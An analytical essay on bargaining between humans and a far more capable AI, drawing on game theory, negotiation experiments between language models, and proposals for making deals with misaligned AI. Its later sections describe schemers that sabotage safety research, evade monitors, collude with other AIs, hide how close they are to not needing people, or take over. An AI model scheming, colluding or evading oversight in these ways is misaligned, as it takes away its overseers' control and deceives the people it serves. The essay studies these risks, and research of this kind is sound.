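Punishment could include fines, less electricity or the loss of a deposit, and an AI with a legal right to own property would have more to lose. Once people can't punish the AI, it has to weigh a large theft now against smaller ones for years. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it can take in each later year once people have lost the incentive to produce much, and T what it could collect every year as a tax. It prefers the tax if

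δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value it puts on a tonne next year compared with a tonne now. Suppose it could take 100 tonnes this year and 20 in each later year, or collect 60 every year. It will choose the tax if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and needn't die.

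The same formula applies when people can move to a rival, except that later thefts are smaller because people have taken some of their production elsewhere.

When the AI has only one chance, people can protect themselves by mining no more zinc than they need. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay first. Thompson bases this case on economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. If trading is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 40, it will pay in advance as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. If the AI ignored people instead, they would be poor but still alive.

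Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient.

The fourth condition, which may matter more than the other three, is that people are the best way for the AI to get what it wants from the land. Patience protects people only while this is true. It is true in all of the cases above, because the AI needs people to produce the zinc. Suppose instead that the AI could take over the mines and install machines, which would give it no zinc in the first year and 90 tonnes a year after that. An AI that values next year's zinc at less than two thirds of this year's will keep taxing people at 60 tonnes a year, while a more patient one will replace them.

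Thompson replies that even an AI that was better at mining might leave it to people, because its computing power could be worth more in designing spacecraft or tiny machines. This is Smith's argument about scarce computing power, and it has the same weakness, because the AI has to want human work more than the land, energy and materials that people use up. Grace's argument that work is hard to take by force applies only if the AI wants the work.

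Thompson also considers an AI that doesn't need anything people produce but harms them, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could give it something in exchange for stopping, if such a deal were easy to arrange. But they would need to have something it wanted, and if it could take that by force, they would again need a way to deter theft.

Even when people avoid ruin in the model, they may be left badly off. An AI that taxes people gives them nothing in return, and Thompson accepts that his reasoning would apply equally to a slave owner, who provides slaves with food, health care and education only as far as these increase their output.

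## Does the larger agent always get the better of the bargain?

When a larger agent would rather trade than take, the two sides still have to agree on terms. In the earlier example of a cat video and hamburgers, the person gains from any price above one hamburger, and the AI gains from any price below four. The price determines how they divide the surplus, which is the total gain from the trade.

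The larger agent does not always get the better of the bargain. It has an advantage in a single sale if it has thought of something the other side hasn't. But a very simple agent can sometimes dictate terms to a very clever one, and AI models have sometimes got worse deals when they knew more.

### Selling a firm

The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper use the sale of a firm to show how unawareness affects trade. Suppose the firm is equally likely to be worth 100 or 80, so 90 on average. The buyer has thought of an innovation that has an even chance of adding 20 to the firm's value. The seller has thought of a lawsuit that has an even chance of costing the firm 20. Neither is aware of the possibility the other has thought of.

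| Who is valuing the firm | What they take into account | Average value | Expected gain from a sale at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Innovation | 100 | 10 |
| Seller | Lawsuit | 80 | 10 |
| Someone aware of everything | Both | 90 | 0 for each side |

Both sides expect to gain 10, but the sale creates nothing, so they can't both be right.

A classic theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey seems to rule out the larger agent getting the better of the bargain. It applies to rational agents who start with the same prior and trade only because they have different information. If it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade, neither can expect to gain. Each should treat the other's willingness as a warning. If a well-informed buyer wants to buy, for example, the seller should consider that the item may be worth more than the buyer is offering.

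The firm's buyer gets no such warning. He thinks the seller has overlooked the innovation. As far as he can tell, she values the firm at 90 and is indifferent to selling it at that price, so he learns nothing from her willingness to sell. She reasons about him in the same way. The classic theorem assumes that each side can at least conceive of what the other might know.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved a weaker theorem that still holds. With a common prior, it can't be common knowledge that both sides strictly prefer to trade. In *Speculative Trade under Unawareness* (2014), Meier and Schipper extend the theorem to infinitely many possibilities and point out that even a tiny transaction cost rules out this kind of speculation. Suppose each side pays a fee of 1. Both still expect to gain 9, but the buyer now expects the seller to refuse, since he thinks she would be giving up a firm she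 values at 90 for only 89 after the fee. If she accepts anyway, he has reason to wonder what she knows. The sale is still possible under the theorem, but at least one side should find it surprising.

Neither side exploits the other in this example, because their blind spots cancel out. Now suppose there is no lawsuit, so the buyer knows everything the seller does and one more thing. The firm is worth 100 on average, but the seller still values it at 90 and will accept 91. She thinks she has made 1, but she has lost 9. The buyer hasn't lied to her or threatened her. Her only clue is that the price is higher than she thinks the firm is worth to anyone. But buyers often have ordinary reasons to pay slightly more, such as owning the factory next door.

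Unawareness can also keep an agent from noticing that the other side knows more. *Unawareness of Theorems* (Galanis, 2007) uses the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog did nothing in the night. Holmes infers from this that there was no intruder. Watson hasn't thought about the dog. He correctly rules out each way he can imagine Holmes finding out, such as asking a policeman, and validly concludes that Holmes doesn't know either. If Holmes then offered him an even bet that there was no intruder, Watson would see no reason to refuse.

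This also limits Aumann's agreement theorem. In Galanis's model, two agents can exchange estimates until they agree about everything in the picture they share. One of them may still have a different private estimate, based on a connection the other has never thought of, so they can still trade.

### When the larger agent speaks up

The firm's buyer could have told the seller about the innovation but had no reason to. Economists who study contracts have looked for cases in which the more aware side has a reason to share what it knows.

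Insurers spend a lot of money finding out what can go wrong, so they may know of risks their customers have never considered. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) gives the example of a homeowner who has never thought about tsunamis. She will start to think about them if the policy mentions them, so the insurer has to decide whether to include them. With a single insurer, there is always an equilibrium (a stable outcome in which neither side wants to change its behavior) where the insurer leaves something out, but there may be none where it mentions everything. If the policy leaves out tsunamis, it still looks complete to the homeowner, and she discovers the gap only after a tsunami hits.

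An employer can save money in a similar way. In Auster's *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (2012), a firm's owner knows that one of its products might harm customers and lead to a recall, but the manager he wants to hire has never considered this. Suppose she wants average pay of at least 100, and the chance of a recall is 20%. The owner can offer her 100 in every situation she has thought of and nothing after a recall. She expects 100, but the job pays 80 on average.

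The owner may still prefer to tell her. If careful management makes a recall much less likely, he can reward her through her pay for avoiding one, but only if she knows it could happen. Keeping quiet about an unlikely event also saves him little. Auster finds that the owner reveals events that are unlikely but give strong evidence of how hard the manager has worked.

An employer sometimes benefits from staying silent because the employee hasn't noticed her own options. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) models employees who work well out of habit and have never thought of slacking off. A contract full of targets and bonuses would draw their attention to the possibility, and the employer would then have to pay for effort it used to get for free. When the employer can't tell which employees are aware, the best contract spells everything out if few are unaware and stays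 vague if many are.

*Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) finds a similar pattern in financial advice. An expert tells an investor about every possibility if the investor already knows about most of them, but otherwise reveals only some or none. This is discouraging for very small agents, which may be told the least because they know so little.

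In all but the last of these cases, the more aware side writes the contract. In Francetich and Schipper's *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), the less aware side does. Suppose a professor wants her house remodeled and thinks a contractor's costs must be either $2,000 or $3,000 a room. If his costs are really $4,000, he will explain how that can happen, because otherwise she won't offer him enough to take the job. If a new technique has cut his costs to $1,000, he will say nothing and accept an offer meant for someone with higher costs. Francetich and Schipper prove that, in general, when the buyer is unaware only of high costs, every high-cost seller tells her about them, and when she is unaware only of low costs, no seller does.

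She also can't draw conclusions from the contractor's silence. If a used-car dealer won't show a customer the service record, the customer can guess that it's bad. But as Francetich and Schipper note, a customer who has never heard of service records can't make this guess.

Competition between larger agents helps the smaller one. In Auster's model, an employer can win over all the workers by revealing one more possibility and offering slightly better terms, so with enough rivals, employers reveal everything. Filiz-Ozbay finds that competition between insurers makes full disclosure possible in equilibrium but doesn't always guarantee it. The firm's seller might get a fair price even without an explanation. If a second buyer had also thought of the innovation, the two would bid the price up toward 100. But this works only if the rivals have noticed the same thing and don't agree to share the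 profit.

### A simple player against an unlimited one

A single sale gives the smaller agent little chance to push back. But when two agents deal with each other repeatedly, being simple can be an advantage, just as even a clever customer can't negotiate a discount with a vending machine.

Game theorists study this with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton's current state determines its next move, and the other player's move determines which state it enters next. The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, by Fortnow and Whang, uses these payoffs, with the larger player's listed first.

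| | Smaller player cooperates | Smaller player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Larger player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Larger player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, study a repeated game between a finite automaton and a player with unlimited reasoning power. They assume the automaton can always return to any of its states, so no early mistake is permanent. The unlimited player then has a strategy that does as well as possible against every such automaton. But using it makes the unlimited player predictable, and the weaker player can sometimes exploit this predictability to "blackmail" the stronger one.

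A machine with four states can get the better of a larger player. Suppose it alternates between cooperating and defecting as long as the larger player always cooperates. If the larger player defects, the machine defects until the larger player has cooperated twice in a row, then starts again by cooperating.

- If the larger player puts up with this, it gets 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5. The machine averages 3.5.
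- If the larger player defects whenever the machine cooperates, it gets 4 and then has to accept two rounds of 0, an average of about 1.33.
- If the larger player always defects, it soon gets 1 in every round.

The larger player does best by giving in to the blackmail, although each side could have had 3 in every round. The blackmail works because the machine can't change its strategy. A person trying the same thing would have to convince the other side that she wouldn't relent. The blackmail also fails if the larger player has a better option, such as dealing with a different machine or taking what it wants by force.

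The result reverses in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The machine can't reward the larger player for complying, because it would lose whatever it gave. Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player can push any finite automaton down to the payoff that the automaton can guarantee itself. In Matching Pennies, for example, both players show heads or tails, and the larger player wins a point from the smaller one if they match and loses a point if they don't. If the machine never acts at random, the larger player can learn to predict it and then win every round.

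The larger player can sometimes learn to predict a machine quickly. Fortnow and Whang show that in Matching Pennies, the number of rounds needed grows only as a fixed power of the number of the machine's states. The larger player learns from each lost round where its model of the machine is wrong.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a tiny machine can keep its behavior secret for much longer. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton with n states that defects until the other player makes a particular sequence of n − 1 moves. After that, it cooperates for as long as the other player defects. Whatever order the larger player searches in, it will miss some sequence for the first 2^(n−1) rounds, which is about a million rounds for a machine with 21 states. Intelligence helps little, because the larger player learns almost nothing about the right sequence from a failed attempt. The alien described earlier,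 who ignored anyone without the password, posed the same problem.

Finding the machine's secret sequence raises the larger player's payoff from at most 1 a round to 4, but the machine then gets nothing. During the search, the machine gets 4 every time the larger player tries a cooperative move. A smaller agent with a secret may therefore do best if no one ever discovers it.

Some machines are even harder to deal with. An automaton might punish the larger player forever for its first move, before the larger player had any way to know that the move was a mistake. A smaller player that is an efficient computer program can be harder still to deal with than a finite automaton. Fortnow and Whang describe one such program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A best reply to it exists, but any reply that a computer program can find scores at least one point a round less.

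### How large the advantage has to be

These results assume the larger player can reason without limit. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) studies zero-sum games in which both players are finite automata but one has more states. As both machines grow, the average outcome per round approaches what two perfectly rational players would get in a single round, which in Matching Pennies is a draw on average. This is true even if the larger machine's number of states is a fixed power of the smaller one's, such as its cube (a billion states against a thousand).

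The smaller machine can protect itself by picking a long pattern of moves at random. There are 2^1000 possible patterns of 1,000 heads and tails, and a machine that could store whichever one was picked would need at least 2^1000 states. So to keep its advantage as both machines grow, the larger one's size has to grow faster than any fixed power of the smaller one's.

A machine with 2^1000 states needs only 1,000 bits of memory, less than a single text message can hold, so counting states makes it sound much larger than it is. An ordinary computer could record the other player's whole pattern the first time and win every round when it repeats. Ben-Porath's result therefore offers little protection against an opponent that can record past moves. Tossing a coin in every round is much safer, because a player who does that breaks even on average at Matching Pennies against anyone.

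Coin tosses are less useful in a sale, where both sides can gain and the smaller agent wants a good price as well as protection from prediction. Researchers have now studied such cases by having AI models of unequal strength negotiate with each other.

### A market run by AI models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the AI company ran in December 2025, in which AI models bought and sold its employees' belongings. Each of the 69 employees who took part got $100 to spend. A model interviewed them about what they wanted to sell, what they might like to buy and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a chat channel without checking back with anyone.

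The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Only one run counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the actual goods.

People with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so using Haiku cost people roughly an eighth of the price. Some differences were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

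The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. They also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold in each, seeing all the results but not which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The runs also involved different purchases, which could affect the rankings. Someone who got a snowboard she loved might prefer that run even if she overpaid by $2.

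Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Agents with aggressive instructions sold items for about $6 more, but almost entirely because their owners had set higher asking prices. The participants were colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, so the results may not carry over to a market where companies try to maximize profit.

### When the stronger model wins

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models negotiate a supply contract 9,840 times. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. One part of the study paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini.

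| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |

The stronger model did better in both roles, partly because it held out longer as a seller. Replacing the seller changed the buyer's share by about 11 points on average, compared with about 7 for replacing the buyer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's, and that larger versions of the Qwen model got better deals in both roles.

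Strength predicted bargaining results much less well when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was one of the three strongest models in the study, but it kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the other two, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9%. Gemini opened with very demanding offers and Qwen was a soft seller, so bargaining style can outweigh general ability.

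Patience mattered more than either. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each would lose by waiting. For example, a patient agent might value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents, and an impatient one at 40 cents. When both agents were the same model, a patient buyer got 70.9% of the surplus from an impatient seller, while an impatient buyer got 40.2% from a patient seller. Game theory predicts shares of about 91% and 13%, but the models tended to settle closer to an even split. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain, though that was only about 15% of all the variation.

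So a weaker agent may do well if it can wait. A person who lists her house before she has to move can turn down low offers from a much shrewder buyer. But as we saw earlier, Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient. If so, waiting wouldn't help people much.

The weakest models also agreed to contracts that lost money, although their instructions told them to refuse any that would. In negotiations between models in the lowest tier, 19.2% ended in a contract that lost money for one side. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for the strongest models. Usually, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. A smaller agent could avoid this without matching the other side's skill by using a simple program to calculate the expected profit and reject such contracts.

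### When knowing more doesn't help

An agent can also have an information advantage without being more capable. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this by having copies of the same model bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller had a minimum. In some negotiations, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's.

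With each of the five models tested, the side that knew less got between 58% and 70% of the surplus, although standard theory predicts that the better-informed side will get most of it. Suppose a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and knows that the buyer would pay up to $2. The buyer doesn't know the seller's limit and opens with a low offer. The seller could hold out for nearly $2, but instead moves toward the buyer's offer. The informed agents tried to mislead the other side about their own limits, but this helped them little.

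*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models worked out what the other side cared about but didn't use that knowledge to get better terms for themselves. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse, because the seller gave the buyer what it wanted without asking for anything in return.

By contrast, in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), better-informed suppliers opened with higher prices, conceded less and kept more of the surplus. In one set of negotiations, a moderate information gap prevented nearly all agreement. But each group had only three runs, so this evidence is much weaker than that from the rice and soap study, which covered hundreds of negotiations.

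I don't expect larger agents to keep wasting what they know. The models in these studies learned mainly to be helpful and agreeable, and training can change that. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible. As a buyer, it pushed the price down by 45% of the surplus in the kind of negotiation it had trained for. As a seller, it pushed the price up by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. The trained model also became less honest. When both sides trained together, they closed fewer deals, so the total gain from trade fell.

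### Noticing a bad deal without understanding it

Meier and Schipper describe an argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin that people should learn from experience to suspect that they are unaware of something. People who have been surprised before, or have met others who had thought of things they hadn't, have reason to expect more surprises. They may then be wary of a trade that seems good only because the two sides see things differently.

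The firm's seller could use this suspicion to protect herself even if neither she nor her lawyer guessed that there might be an innovation. She could sell only half the firm, for example. At the same price per share, she would lose 4.5 on average instead of 9, because she would still own half of whatever the buyer had noticed. She could also ask for a share of the profit if the buyer resold the firm within a few years.

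An agent may also be misled by one that reasons more deeply about others. Suppose a shopper judges how badly a dealer wants to sell by how eager he looks. If the dealer knows this, he can pretend to be bored. To see through him, she would have to think about what he thinks about her. However many steps of this reasoning she can manage, a dealer who can manage one more may still be able to mislead her.

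Nitay Alon and colleagues (2024) propose a way around this in *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy*. Their agent checks whether events fit any of its own models of the other player, and treats a persistent mismatch as a sign of manipulation, without trying to work out what a deeper reasoner is doing. It then switches to a strategy that hurts the other player, even if it also hurts itself. In simulated games, this made deeper reasoners exploit it less and led to more equal results. Like the blackmailing machine, the agent relies on a fixed response that a cleverer opponent has to take into account.

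People do something similar when they change garages. A driver may not know whether her brakes needed replacing, but she can notice that she pays twice as much as her neighbors every year. The test can produce false alarms, since she may drive more than they do. A mechanic who knows about the test can also overcharge her by just less than she would notice, but it still limits how much he can take.

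Buyers can best tell whether they overpaid when they have another price to compare with. A shopper who pays too much for rice can check the price in the next store. In Project Deal, comparing prices would have exposed very little overpaying, because hardly anyone knows what a broken folding bike should cost.

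## Can the two sides believe each other's statements and promises?

Unless a shopper can compare prices, she has to decide whether the seller is credible, meaning that she has reason to believe him given his interests. A shared language doesn't settle this, because he can use it to lie as easily as to tell the truth. Promises are harder to judge than statements because there is nothing yet to check them against.

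### What a biased adviser can say

Suppose a roofer has inspected a roof and knows what share of it needs replacing. The owner can't check, and wants to replace exactly that share. The roofer would like to replace five percentage points more, because a bigger job pays better. If the owner believed his figure, he would add five points. If she expected this and subtracted five, he would add ten. So she can't rely on any exact figure from him.

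Economists call statements cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making them and the listener can't verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such a speaker can still convey something by being vague, in effect reporting only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through the case where every amount of damage is equally likely and each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wanted. Let the damage run from 0 to 1, and let b be the roofer's bias, here 1/20. To remove the temptation to exaggerate, each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first range has length x, then N ranges have a total length of Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x has to be more than zero,

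2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the roofer has at most three credible messages.

| What the roofer says | Damage he has found | Share the owner replaces |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 13% | 7% |
| "Some" | 13 to 47% | 30% |
| "A lot" | 47 to 100% | 73% |

If he finds 10% damage, he would like to replace 15%, which is closer to 7% than to 30%, so he has no reason to exaggerate. With a bias of 1/4, even two ranges fail because the left side is then exactly 1, so the owner learns nothing from him and replaces half the roof.

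In this formula, the number of credible messages depends only on how far the two sides' goals differ, not on how much the speaker knows. A roofer with a scanner that measured damage to the nearest millimeter would still have three credible messages, worth at most 1.6 bits. The critical rate, by contrast, grows with the number of distinctions the larger agent makes. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to AI agents that run mobile phone networks, and points out that a larger vocabulary doesn't help once the agents have different goals.

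The listener can sometimes get around the limit by asking about something else. In an example Wolitzky gives, a seller has two goods and a customer will buy one at most. The seller earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better for the customer. His advice raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds, and both sides gain. A smaller agent could likewise ask a larger one to compare options that the larger one values equally. But if the seller earned slightly more from one good, he would be tempted to recommend it every time. Wolitzky doubts that results like this survive small changes in what the speaker wants.

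A second adviser can also help. Suppose two roofers inspect the roof separately, and the owner will leave it alone unless their figures match. Each would rather do the right repair than none, so neither gains by exaggerating alone. But they could agree to add the same five points, and two honest roofers whose measurements differed slightly would both lose the job.

Cheap talk is one extreme. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the other, where a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, like a roofer who has to show dated photographs. An interactive proof brings communication closer to this second extreme, because a false claim is very unlikely to pass the verifier's checks.

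### Promises from an agent nobody can predict

The larger agent may be able to predict whether the smaller one will keep its word, much as a parent can often tell whether a four-year-old will share the cake. The smaller agent usually can't do the same.

In a 2022 essay on decision theory, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that most bargains with a superintelligence fail because people can't tell whether it will keep its word. Suppose people still have something it needs, such as the power to release it from a sealed computer, and they offer this in exchange for a small part of the universe. The AI will agree whether or not it means to keep the bargain. If people can't tell which it intends, they will make the same decision either way, so the AI gains nothing by being sincere. An AI that cares only about results has a reason to keep its word only if people would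 have refused the bargain had it planned to break it.

This argument is strong for a single promise to people who can't punish a breach, but weaker if they can detect even a few false promises. Suppose release is worth 100 to the AI and keeping its promise would reduce that by 10. If people could spot a false promise one time in five, and never mistook a sincere one for a lie, lying would be worth 80 on average and sincerity 90. So people may get a more reliable promise by asking for less. But their test would have to work on an agent much cleverer than they are, and the AI would have to be unable to change its mind after passing it.

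Still, an agent can sometimes trust another without being able to predict its actions. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played as well themselves, but they had good reason to expect it to win. Benja Fallenstein and Soares used the term Vingean reflection for how an agent might reason about another that is too clever for it to predict. The term is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't foresee in detail what much smarter minds would do. The agent has to reason that the other will have made sure its action is safe, whatever that action is, rather than predict a specific action and judge whether it is safe.

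That second kind of reasoning runs into a problem in logic. Suppose a program acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it plans to build a successor with the same rule. The successor will prove that each of its actions is safe before it acts. To conclude that those actions are safe, the first program has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. The logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent system of proof that includes basic arithmetic can establish "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So if both programs use the same system, the first would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe, and it could then choose those actions itself.

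The first program can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but then each generation is weaker than the last. A larger agent can therefore formally trust a smaller one more easily than a smaller agent can trust a larger one. Using probabilities may avoid this problem. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that estimates how likely mathematical statements are to be true and learns to trust its own later, better estimates.

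But this research is mainly about an agent that designs its successor and knows what the successor is meant to pursue. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it was trying to win. People who faced a superintelligence with unknown goals couldn't learn those goals from a proof that it reasoned flawlessly.

### Substitutes for insight

People trust banks and surgeons without being able to follow their reasoning, so a smaller agent may have grounds for believing a larger one that don't depend on understanding its reasoning. Each of these grounds still requires the smaller agent to verify something, though usually less than the contents of the larger agent's mind.

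The most familiar reason to trust a promise is that the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose an AI gains one unit a year from trading with people, and there is a 10% chance each year that it will stop needing them. The trade it can still expect after this year is worth nine units, so it will keep a promise if it would gain less than that by breaking it. If the chance rises to 50%, the remaining trade is worth only one unit. People therefore need to know whether the AI kept its earlier promises and how soon it will be able to do without them. The second is much harder to find out, and an AI close to that point would have a reason to hide it, so a good record is least reliable when the AI is gaining power quickly.

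People could also rely on a third party of comparable ability, such as a second AI system that reads the first one's plans and reports whether it intends to cheat. They wouldn't need to understand the subject, but they would have to verify that the two systems weren't colluding and that the second would lose something by lying. Two systems with similar training may have similar goals, though, and could gain more by dividing people's property between themselves than by exposing each other.

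The smaller side needs less trust if the larger side pays first, as Thompson's AI does when it pays for zinc before anyone mines it. The smaller side then only has to confirm that the payment has arrived, is worth having and can't be taken back. Gold in a vault can be taken back if the AI can break into the vault. A proof of a theorem meets all three conditions, because people can check it and can't be made to forget it. A design for a drug might not, because the drug could do something its buyers don't notice. Once the AI has paid, people might cheat it, but if it can predict them well, it risks less by going first than they would.

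Computer programs can also read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could produce cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two such programs get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1.

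Demanding an identical copy is very strict, so Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, which also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor, implies that two of these programs will both find the proof and cooperate rather than wait for each other forever.

To use this method, the smaller agent must verify that the code it reads is the code that will run, and work out what that code will do. Nobody can yet do the second for a neural network with billions of parameters. But the smaller agent might not have to read the larger one's code if the two gave the payment to a short program that releases it when a proof checker accepts a particular theorem. People trading with an AI, for example, could read a 50-line program, but they would also have to make sure that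 the AI couldn't override it, such as by breaking into the computer it ran on.

### Offering a deal to an AI system

The most detailed proposals for deals with AI concern systems less capable than a superintelligence. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a schemer, an AI that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, at a stage when it has less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting control. A stronger model will soon replace it, and that model may not share its goals. The schemer can negotiate with people, but it can't reach an agreement with a successor that doesn't exist yet.

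People would ask the AI to reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security holes it has found. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until people had better tools for examining the stored records and could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would have to trust the foundation more than the company, and it would get paid only if people were still in charge.

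The delay is a clever answer to Soares's problem because it lets people rely on insight they will have later. It fails if the AI cares only about the near future. It also won't deter an AI that expects to be in control before anyone examines the records.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favors buying things that people can check quickly, such as a demonstration that the AI can evade its monitors. Honest work on alignment research is harder to check, and a promise not to take over is harder still, because people would have to be sure that every copy of the AI was keeping it.

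Doubt about payment also raises the price an AI will ask. Suppose it would accept a guaranteed $1 million but thinks there is only a 25% chance that people will pay. If it cares only about the average payoff, it will want a promise of $4 million. If its help is worth $3 million to them, there is no deal, although both sides would gain from one if they trusted each other. People can't always solve this by offering more, because a huge offer is hard to believe.

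In 2024 the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that the law should give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They compared the situation without these rights to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which people and AI each do best by trying to disarm the other first. With these rights, the two sides could make many small trades, and an attack would put all future trades at risk. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Salib said that an agent with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left. He points out that corporations own property and sign contracts without being conscious.

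This amounts to repeated dealing, with a court as the third party. It could work well between sides of roughly equal strength. But a court can enforce a contract only against someone who can't ignore the court, so an AI too powerful for the police to control would keep its contracts only if it had some other reason to. Owning property could also help an AI become that powerful, because it could pay for computers to run more copies of itself.

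The Cipher Brief's *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) objects to AI rights on different grounds, arguing that AI systems feel nothing and have no preferences of their own, and that giving them rights would upset the political and ethical order. The claim about feelings doesn't answer Salib, whose argument is about incentives. Alexa Pan, a researcher at Redwood Research, similarly told Transformer that an AI only has to act as though it can make deals. But if an AI had no stable preferences at all, there would be nothing to offer it in return.

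Some objections apply even if the AI does want something. Offering $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming might teach a model to scheme and save the evidence so that it can claim the money. It is also unclear who the other party is, since a promise by one copy of a model in one conversation may not bind the other copies. A company can't promise a share of the distant future on behalf of humanity, and governments may object if it tries. Salib himself thinks that confessing is often against the AI's interests, because its developers may respond by altering it or keeping it out of use.

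### Why should an AI believe people?

An AI system may have a richer world model than its developers and still be easier to deceive, because they control nearly everything it sees and remembers. Developers routinely put models in invented situations to find out what they will do, so a model offered money for admitting its real goals has good reason to suspect another test.

Developers can also change what a model believes. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents works fairly well at making it believe plausible falsehoods, and larger models seem no more resistant. The essay concludes that developers could tamper with every source of information their current AI systems have.

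A more capable AI that does research inside the company may have some hope of judging whether it is being deceived. To be useful, it would need accurate knowledge of the field, including how hard it is to deceive an AI. It could also reason that if everything it saw were fake, its choices would hardly matter, so it should act as if the world were roughly as it appears. That is a reason to set aside total deception, but the AI might still face one false offer in an otherwise real world, which is more likely.

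Negotiating is risky for the AI even if the offer is real. People may learn from its interest that it is misaligned and then retrain it without compensating it, while the AI by default forgets the conversation. One remedy is to tell every model, aligned or not, to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that its willingness to discuss terms does not reveal whether it is.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes three rules for developers. They should never deceive a model about a deal or stage a fake one. They should choose a phrase that they will use only when telling the truth, and block everyone else from sending it. If a model harms its own interests by helping people, especially because it was deceived, the developers should compensate it later. A model that believed the promise of compensation could act on an offer without first checking that the offer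 was genuine.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for a fictional company. Only a few administrators could use the special phrase. The company would log each use, publish a report every quarter and protect employees who revealed violations. It would also train later models on its internal records of how it followed the policy, including any violations.

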